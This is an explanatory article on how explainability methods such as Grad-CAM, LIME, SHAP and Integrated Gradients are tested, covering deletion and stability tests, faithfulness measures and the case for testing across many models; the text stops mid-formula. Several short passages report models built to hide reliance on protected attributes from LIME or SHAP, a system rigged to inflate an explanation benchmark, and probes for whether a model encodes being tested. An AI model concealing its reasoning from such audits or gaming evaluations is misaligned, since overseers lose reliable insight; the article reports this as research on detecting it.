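# Testing explanation methods across models and inputs

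## Explanation methods and the two ways of testing them

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers. An explanation method takes a model, usually together with one input, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. The account might be a heatmap over a photograph or a few sentences of text. Doctors want explanations so they can check that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this lending case in detail.

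Dozens of explanation methods exist and they often disagree, so people test them. Some tests run the methods on many inputs to one model, while others use many models as well as many inputs. The method that scores best can differ between the two designs.

### One photograph, two maps

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave an image classifier a photograph of a cat and a dog, then used several methods to locate the evidence for each animal. Guided Backpropagation, which passes a signal backwards through the network to the pixels, produced a sharp map that hardly changed between the labels "tiger cat" and "boxer". Their own method, Grad-CAM, produced a coarse patch over the cat for "tiger cat" and over the dog for "boxer". The two methods thus differed on which regions mattered, even with the same photograph and network.

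An explanation map should show what the network relied on, which may not be where a person would point. Most people would prefer the Grad-CAM map here because it highlights the cat, but that map would be wrong if the network had learned to score "tiger cat" partly from the background. Judging the two maps properly would require a record of what the network relied on, and anyone who had that record would not need the maps.

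*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that when a heatmap highlights the object, the model and the explanation method may both have worked or both have failed, and when it misses the object, either could be at fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had described a similar problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Every test they could think of failed to separate errors by the model, errors by the method and artifacts of altering the input, so they designed their method from axioms instead of using such tests as a guide.

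A common solution is to have a person supply the answer, for instance by drawing a box around the object. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. A hand-drawn box captures at best the first kind. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, their method marked pixels on a butterfly and also on the leaf beneath it. The leaf may well have helped the network, but scoring the method against a box around the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors.

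Practitioners often see explanation methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study of how practitioners settle such disagreements, 86% of responses showed that participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

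### The methods

Most methods in this literature are feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output.

The simplest explanation method uses gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each pixel or number in the input changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to image classifiers as "saliency maps". Gradients are known to miss some inputs that affect the output. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stay flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though that input alone raised the output.

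Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, fixes this. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by how much that feature changed. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half and the change is 2, so the input gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

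The baseline is a setting, meaning a choice made within a method, and changing it can change the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, where both inputs are 1. Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly between the two numbers when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second number when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different starting point.

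Grad-CAM works on a convolutional network, a kind of image model that scans a picture with small local filters. It takes the grids of activity in a late layer, weights each grid by its average gradient for the chosen label, adds the grids up and keeps only the positive part. The result is coarse because each grid has few cells, 14 by 14 in one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), doesn't need access to the model's internals. To explain a prediction about an image, it cuts the image into patches, greys out random sets of them, and records the model's output on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg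 and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output from adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Exact calculation becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most versions approximate the scores. The user also has to decide how to represent a "missing" feature.

Attention-based methods apply to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each position in the input draws on every other position. Attention rollout, for example, combines these weights across layers to trace the output back to parts of the input.

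Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder to describe what is active inside the model. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Finally, a language model can write out reasons before or after its answer. These explanations are the easiest to obtain and read, but the procedure does not guarantee that the written reasons produced the answer.

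White-box methods use a model's gradients, weights or internal activations. LIME and the general form of SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so they also work on models that a company lets people use only through an interface.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human. Most later testing relies on this distinction. The paper argues that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

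A survey by Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, measured plausibility. For photographs of familiar animals, 148 people chose up to two favourites from as many as six explanations, without seeing the methods' names. ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for its two rivals. Its scores were associated with features that the respondents expected to matter, such as the stripes on tigers and zebras. The vote could not show whether the network used the stripes.

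Checking whether explanations make users better at a task doesn't test whether they describe the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

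Language models widen the gap because they write fluently. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can persuade readers and still miss the computations that led to the answer. Because nobody observes those computations directly, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and their conclusions can change with the task and the model. One common proxy is the deletion test, which removes the parts an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

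### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different methods or measures rarely share a scale. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of the 25 data scientists said that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. It makes more sense to compare orders, and the usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means exact reversal. With n items and no ties, it equals

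1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose four methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one model and 2, 1, 4, 3 on another. Each method's rank differs by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/60 = 0.6.

Papers use this number to measure two things that are easy to confuse. One is how similarly two explanations of the same output rank the input features. Sarpong and Commey report that the median for such pairs in the study by Krishna and colleagues was below 0.5. The other is ranking transfer, the degree to which a ranking of explanation methods found on one model holds on another.

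### One row or the whole grid

The score of explanation method E on model f and input x is s(E, f, x), where s is the measure the tester has chosen. The scores for one method form a grid of models by inputs.

| | Input x₁ | Input x₂ | Input x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model f₁ | s(E, f₁, x₁) | s(E, f₁, x₂) | s(E, f₁, x₃) |
| Model f₂ | s(E, f₂, x₁) | s(E, f₂, x₂) | s(E, f₂, x₃) |
| Model f₃ | s(E, f₃, x₁) | s(E, f₃, x₂) | s(E, f₃, x₃) |

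Fixed-model evaluation fills one row, say that of f₁, and averages across it:

(1/n) × [s(E, f₁, x₁) + … + s(E, f₁, xₙ)].

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) defines a method's quality this way, as an average over a dataset for one given model. Model-and-input evaluation fills every row and averages over all m × n cells.

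The row average shows which method suits a particular model. A bank auditing the one credit model it uses needs only this average. The grid average shows which method to expect to work on a new model, which matters when choosing the default in a software library. The two averages can favor different methods. Suppose method A averages 0.8 on f₁ but 0.4 on f₂ and f₃, while method B averages 0.6 on all three. A has the higher row average on f₁, but B has the higher grid average, 0.60 to 0.53.

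The role of the model f in s(E, f, x) is easy to overlook. Rawal and colleagues point out that a test with one fixed correct explanation per input, like the box around the butterfly, rewards a method for giving the same explanation whatever the model. They instead propose model relativism, the principle that a good test should favour different explanations for two models that make similar predictions by different internal means.

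In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested nearly every combination of 13 methods and eight image models on the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each model by how often the peak of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.35, compared with about 0 for randomly shuffled rankings, so the ranking on one model only weakly predicted the ranking on another. Scoring heatmaps by whether their peaks land on the object measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Attention rollout ran on only one of the eight models because the others lack the attention structure it reads.

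Running every method on every model separates disagreement caused by the methods from disagreement caused by the models. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP on the same neural network, so that disagreement comes from the methods alone. It also reports −0.239 between a modified LIME on a neural network and ordinary LIME on a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. That comparison changes both the model and the method, so it cannot establish whether one or both caused the disagreement.

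### How models can differ

"Many models" can mean several things, and a grid supports conclusions only about the kinds of difference it contains.

- Random seed. The seed fixes a network's starting weights and, usually, the order of its training examples. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training can end at different weights that compute exactly the same function, and they require an explanation method to give identical scores in that case.
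- Training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy partly through header words such as "Posting". With the headers gone, a classifier for the same task picked up the names of frequent posters.
- Training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to copy another model's predictions while producing different explanations.
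- Architecture. Convolutional networks and transformers move information from input to output in different ways, and some methods assume one of them.
- Base model. Developers build many language models by further training one large existing model, so two systems for the same task may start from Llama or from something unrelated. A group of models that share an architecture or a base model is a model family.
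- Planted rule. Experimenters can train a model to follow a rule that they chose themselves, which gives them at least part of the missing answer key.

These differences often occur together. Nishankar and colleagues compared eight models ranging from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture and size varied at once, and they declined to separate the two. A grid can also vary too little. Fifty convolutional networks that differ only in their seeds give a good estimate for another such network, but hardly any evidence about a transformer.

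## Tests that keep the model fixed and change the inputs

To score explanations of a fixed model without knowing the correct explanation, researchers usually change the input. In a deletion test, they remove the parts of the input ranked most important in the explanation and measure how the model's output changes. In a stability test, they alter the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes.

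### Deleting words and keeping words

In an invented example, a classifier reads the review "This film was surprisingly moving" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is positive. Method A ranks the words in the order moving, surprisingly, film, was, this. Method B ranks them surprisingly, film, moving, was, this. A deletion test removes the words in each method's order and runs the classifier again after each removal. The reverse test, often called insertion, starts with no words and adds them in the same order, so the classifier sees only the top-ranked words in the early steps.

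| Number of top words | A: removed | A: only these kept | B: removed | B: only these kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.812 | 0.678 | 0.720 |

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two scores that most later work on text uses. Let m(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x, and let r be the top-ranked words. Then

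comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the words, and low sufficiency is good because it means the words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. With one word, method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Method B has 0.05 and 0.35, so A is better on both measures.

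These scores depend on how many words r contains. Plotting a whole column of the table as a perturbation curve and taking the area under it avoids having to choose one number of words. This area is the column average up to a constant. A smaller area is better for deletion, since the probability should drop early, and a larger area is better for insertion. Some papers instead report the area over the deletion curve, which is the average drop from the original 0.90, or 0.305 for A and 0.222 for B. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words so that long and short documents are comparable.

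"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" trained one classifier for each of seven text datasets and explained it with LIME, gradients and attention weights. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring words are removed, on six of the seven. On film reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random word scores. Attention agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked as evidence in those reviews, so for the same model the more plausible method was less faithful by this measure.

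The procedure is the same for images, except that a network expects a full grid of numbers, so the tester has to replace the removed pixels with something. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the standard form, pixel-flipping, which replaces pixels with a placeholder value from most to least relevant. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) does this in 100 steps, using the average colour of the dataset as the placeholder. *Learn to Rank* (2026) adds a test that removes the least important regions first, which should keep accuracy high for as long as possible, and averages its results over black, average-colour and blurred fills.

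### Stability tests

Older stability tests add faint noise δ to an input x and look for the largest value of

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where E is the explanation. A large value means that a tiny change in the input produced a big change in the explanation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, point out that this comparison goes wrong when the noise also changes the prediction. An explanation of "dog" ought to differ from an explanation of "cat". Their suite therefore compares two explanations only if the model's top predicted class is the same for both versions of the image.

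The suite makes five kinds of change: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ran four methods (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients) on three convolutional networks and one transformer. The roughly 70,000 images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO. For each pair of heatmaps they averaged three numbers:

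- structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look;
- the Spearman correlation between all the attribution scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1;
- the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring entries in each map, as a share of all the entries on either list.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
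| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM came first in all 12 combinations of dataset and architecture. It led Integrated Gradients by an average of 0.21, about twice the largest change in any one method's score from switching architectures.

The component scores are more informative than their average. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.966 for rank correlation but only 0.314 for overlap at the top, which means the broad pattern stayed similar while the peak moved. Integrated Gradients scored 0.603 and 0.060 on the same measures. Because of the rescaling, a rank correlation score of 0.5 means no relation, and 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.21. LIME's rank correlation score was nearly as high, at 0.582, but its structural similarity was only about half that of Integrated Gradients (0.342 against 0.706).

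Some of Grad-CAM's lead probably comes from its low resolution. Its maps begin as grids of about 7 by 7 cells, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarseness smooths out small disturbances. They also stress that a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model. A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would get a perfect stability score.

The evidence comparing kinds of change is weaker. Rotation and shifting averaged 0.497, against 0.557 for brightness and noise. But on CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, fewer than 1% of image pairs kept their predicted class after a shift, a brightness change or JPEG compression, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between rotation and noise. So few pairs kept their class partly because the networks were not fine-tuned on either dataset. The suite also compares maps pixel by pixel, so a heatmap that correctly turned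 with a rotated object would lose points.

### What goes in the gap

A photograph with scattered black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so if the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the picture. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random removal to a pixel-flipping comparison of well-known methods and concluded that both contribute to the fall.

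The choice of fill can also change which method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran deletion tests on a single ResNet50, a common convolutional network, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The tests varied only the fill, such as zeros, average values, noise or shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking changed considerably from one fill to another.

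Picard and colleagues trace the problem to an effect that appears even in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order sorts features by wᵢxᵢ, which is the order that Integrated Gradients gives with a zero baseline. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. Only the weights matter in this case, so they conclude that plain gradients, which return the weights, are optimal. For example, with weights of 3 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 5, zeroing changes the output by 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second, while noise changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average. The two tests therefore disagree about which feature matters more.

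On the ResNet50, insertion rankings depended much less on the fill. This is not a strong reason to prefer insertion, because 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. An insertion test begins with an image that is all fill, so it favours whichever method makes the image recognisable to the network fastest. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

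There are several partial fixes. One is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference, and repeats the test with two kinds of perturbation because the choice can affect the result. Picard and colleagues tried the difference with 10 fills and 12 methods, and the rankings were still unstable. Another fix is to have a generative model paint in a realistic background, but this can make a correct explanation fail the test. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow. The generator then replaces the snow with more snow, so the prediction doesn't change.

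Picard and colleagues propose filling in missing pixels from an image optimised so that the activations feeding the network's last layer are zero. This fill removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard fills did. It differs for every network, which complicates comparisons across models. Retraining the network on images with missing pixels would add such images to its training data, but the test would then apply to a different network.

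The same weakness can be exploited in tests on text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector to a classifier so that the system can treat cut-down texts differently from complete ones. On articles about medical trials, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66, and that of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, although the explanations had not improved. Some tests of generative language models have a further problem because they use the attribution scores to determine how much of the input to disturb. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that methods can then lose different amounts of information, which makes the comparison unfair, and it adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

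Researchers can avoid deletion altogether by building inputs whose important parts are known. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) kept a trained network fixed and optimised small patches on a background of noise. In one experiment, one patch raised the output for a chosen class, while a second had almost no effect on that output whether or not the first was present. They then measured how much credit each method gave the irrelevant patch across 1,000 such images, with lower scores being better. Grad-CAM scored 0.135, Integrated Gradients 0.534, plain gradients 0.835 and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, 1.03. This test gives much stronger evidence about what the network used than a hand-drawn box does, although images of two patches on noise are also unlike typical photographs.

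The same study shows why removing features misleads when evidence is redundant. Khakzar and colleagues made pairs of patches in which either patch alone was enough to produce the full output. Removing one changes nothing, so a test that removes features one at a time would give both a score of zero. Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region able to preserve the prediction, had scored best on the irrelevant patch, at 0.047, but here it tended to credit only one patch in each pair. That explanation is perfect by sufficiency but worthless by comprehensiveness, because the other patch still produces the full output when the credited one is removed.

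### Measures that reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues call two faithfulness measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and some input, the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can conflict in this way. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change.

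The proof is a small example in which a model has four features that are either on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and switching off each of the other three alone lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. The example compares three explanations, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed from only the top two features of each.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
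|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first predicts every single-feature change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But with only features 1 and 2 on, the model's score is 1, so keeping that pair preserves little of the score, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers it the most. The model behaves sensibly, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score.

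A constructed example proves that reversals can happen but doesn't show how often. Two studies suggest that disagreement is common in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, compared the rankings from different faithfulness measures. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with other measures (about 0.5 to 0.65), while infidelity and monotonicity had no correlation with the rest. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for commonsense questions. The tests gave opposite results on 36% of the explanations from a Mistral model and 54% of those from a large Llama model.

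Shanklin and colleagues don't think better measurement will resolve these conflicts. A list of important words might mean that the prediction depended on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the tester has to decide which claim matters for the job at hand. In their lending example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 into two shares of 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, which is more than correcting either reason in the notice would remove. The notice therefore names the wrong reasons if it is supposed to help people find errors in their records.

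### Random and inverted explanations

A raw faithfulness score is hard to interpret on its own. A deletion area of 0.6 might be excellent for one photograph and ordinary for another, because some predictions collapse whatever you remove. DeYoung and colleagues therefore reported the score for random word rankings, averaged over ten runs, alongside the scores for the explanation methods. On film reviews, keeping only the randomly chosen words gave a sufficiency of 0.330, against 0.093 for LIME. Lower is better, so LIME's words preserved the prediction far better than random ones did.

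*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) replaces the random explanation with the inverse of the original. The feature with the lowest attribution gets the highest, the second lowest gets the second highest, and so on. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0) becomes (4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1). The new score is the quality of the original minus the quality of its inverse. A score near zero means the original ranking is about as good as an average one, and a negative score means it is worse.

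To check this, they used two tabular datasets small enough to score every possible ranking. With ten features, each input had 3,628,800 rankings. The new score should keep good explanations above bad ones, and it ordered 85% of pairs the same way as the original measure. Subtracting the average of random explanations took more than six random samples to do as well, while the inverse needs only one extra evaluation. The inverse also beat a single random explanation on all five ImageNet networks they tried. It made almost no difference to faithfulness correlation, which often gives different results when run twice on the same input.

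The method makes scores easier to interpret, but it can't correct for a bad fill. Reversing a ranking and then keeping its top features is the same as deleting the top features of the original ranking, so for pixel-flipping the new score equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. In the film-review example, that is 0.812 − 0.595 = 0.217 for method A and 0.720 − 0.678 = 0.042 for method B. Picard and colleagues found that ranking methods by this difference still gave different results from one fill to another.

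### What a fixed-model test can establish

A test on a fixed model can show that one explanation method finds influential inputs better than another on that model, for a given way of removing inputs and a given measure. For example, a bank can replace removed inputs with values that represent an applicant who just qualified for credit, choose a measure that matches what its notices are supposed to tell people, and use the method that scores best. If the bank replaces the model, it needs to run the test again, because the result doesn't show whether the same method would be best on the new one.

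## Why results from a single model are incomplete

People choosing an explanation method for a new model usually have to rely on tests run on other models. If all those tests used one model, they may not show whether a method's explanations depend on the model at all, and a different method may perform best on the new model.

### A method that ignores the model

Suppose two models, f₁(x) = x₁ and f₂(x) = x₂, each take two numbers as input. One explanation method computes the gradient, which is (1, 0) for f₁ and (0, 1) for f₂, so it picks the right input for both. Another method ignores the model and always returns "x₁", which is right for f₁ but wrong for f₂, so a test on f₁ alone would not distinguish the two methods.

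| Method | Correct on f₁ | Correct on f₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "x₁" | 100% | 0% | 50% |

On f₁, both methods give the same explanation for every input, so any score computed from the explanation, the model and the input must be the same for both, however many inputs the test uses. A single deletion on f₂ distinguishes the two methods, because removing x₁ doesn't change the output.

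Testing one model on varied inputs will usually expose a method that always gives the same explanation, because most real models rely on different features for different inputs. But it can miss a method that responds to the input and ignores the model. An edge detector, for example, draws a different map for every photograph, and could score well on a network that relies on outlines. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which Guided Backpropagation behaved like an edge detector. Those experiments randomised the model's weights, which is a practical check for this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a method whose output stays the same after such a change explains nothing about the model.

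An explanation method that uses only the input must return the same explanation for any two models given that input. If the models rely on different features, the explanation is wrong for at least one of them, so testing both is enough to show that the method fails. Testing fifty models that all rely on x₁ would be no more informative than testing one.

The measure used for scoring can also be insensitive to the model. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how some measures break the principle of model relativism, which is that the preferred explanation should be able to change with the model. The paper's example is a linear model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3. Several common measures treat the coefficients as the correct explanation and check only whether the features have the right signs and order. These measures give the same mark to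 every explanation that scores both features positively and the first one higher. The marks don't change if the coefficients become (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01), although the first feature counts 99 times as much as the second in one of these models and about the same in another.

This is a serious flaw if the explanation is supposed to convey how much each feature matters. It is less serious for a notice that only lists reasons in order, since the order is the same in all these models.

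Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that depends on the model's outputs. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation, ignoring signs.
2. Keep only those columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k inputs that are closest on those columns, and predict the model's output from its outputs on these neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.

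The AXE score is the share of inputs for which a prediction based only on the features an explanation names matches the model's output. In one example, the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant, and the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. An explanation that names the first feature scores about 1.0, while one that names the second scores about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the model's output depended on the second feature instead, these scores would swap.

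Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models that based their decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but were built to make LIME or SHAP name harmless features instead. AXE scored the correct explanations above the false ones in all ten set-ups. One measure based on disturbing the inputs failed in three of the ten, and another failed in seven.

AXE, however, rewards features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model used them. If two columns are nearly identical and the model uses only one, an explanation listing the unused column scores about as well as one listing the used column. AXE also can't distinguish the gradient method from the constant method on f₁ alone. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues later applied AXE to groups of equally accurate models.

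### More inputs do not replace more models

Suppose method A really is better than method B on average, and a tester wants to find this out. For each model m and input i, the tester subtracts B's score from A's. The difference is

Dₘᵢ = d + aₘ + bᵢ + cₘᵢ.

Here d is A's average advantage across all the models and inputs of interest, aₘ is how much model m shifts that advantage, bᵢ is how much input i shifts it, and cₘᵢ is the interaction, a shift specific to that combination of model and input. A model that raises both methods' scores equally does not change the advantage.

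If the M models and N inputs are random samples, and both methods run on every combination, the variance of the average difference is

Vm/M + Vi/N + Vmi/(MN),

where Vm, Vi and Vmi are the variances of the model effects, input effects and interactions. More inputs shrink the last two terms but leave Vm/M as it was.

For example, suppose d is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across models and 0.2 across inputs, and no interaction. With one model and 10,000 inputs, the variance of the average is 0.05² + 0.2²/10,000 = 0.002504, so its standard deviation is about 0.050, two and a half times the advantage the tester is trying to detect. If the effects are normally distributed, the chance of picking the wrong winner is as follows.

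| Models | Inputs | Evaluations per method | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.054 | 36% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.050 | 34% |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 0.014 | 8% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.010 | 2.5% |

Testing a single model on 100 times as many inputs barely lowers the error rate. Spreading 10,000 evaluations over 25 models instead of one cuts it from 34% to 8%.

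Drawing conclusions about image classifiers in general from one ResNet50 is closely related to a mistake psychologists call the "stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy". If a brain-imaging study shows people a few nouns and a few verbs, the result strictly holds only for those words unless the analysis treats them as a sample of all nouns and verbs. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that failing to do this inflated test statistics by 50–200% in most of the datasets they re-analysed.

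Even models that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then used them in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but a measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Testing many models doesn't make up for testing few inputs. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing bias and estimated the uncertainty by resampling their data. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence of a difference. Resampling both the seeds and the test's 60 occupations gave 0.132, which is weak evidence.

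Tests of AI agents also have a limit on how much adding inputs can improve reliability. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) ranks models and treats scaffolds and tasks as conditions of the test. Its formula has the same structure as the one used here, with scaffolds taking the place of models. On a web-browsing benchmark, the reliability of the model ranking was 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153.

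Testing with a single setting, such as one prompt wording, can limit a result in the same way as testing a single model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a method for detecting whether a language model's activations encode that it is being tested. The method subtracts the average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that announce a test. Noël tried 36 combinations of wording on four models of different sizes, keeping the task text identical. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Unlimited test items would have raised the reliability of the comparison between models from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541. A test of explanation methods that uses one arbitrary prompt per method could therefore be unreliable even if it covers many models.

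### Scores from different models are on different scales

Averaging over a grid assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same thing on every model. For deletion tests it doesn't. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models, here called g₁ and g₂:

g₁(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

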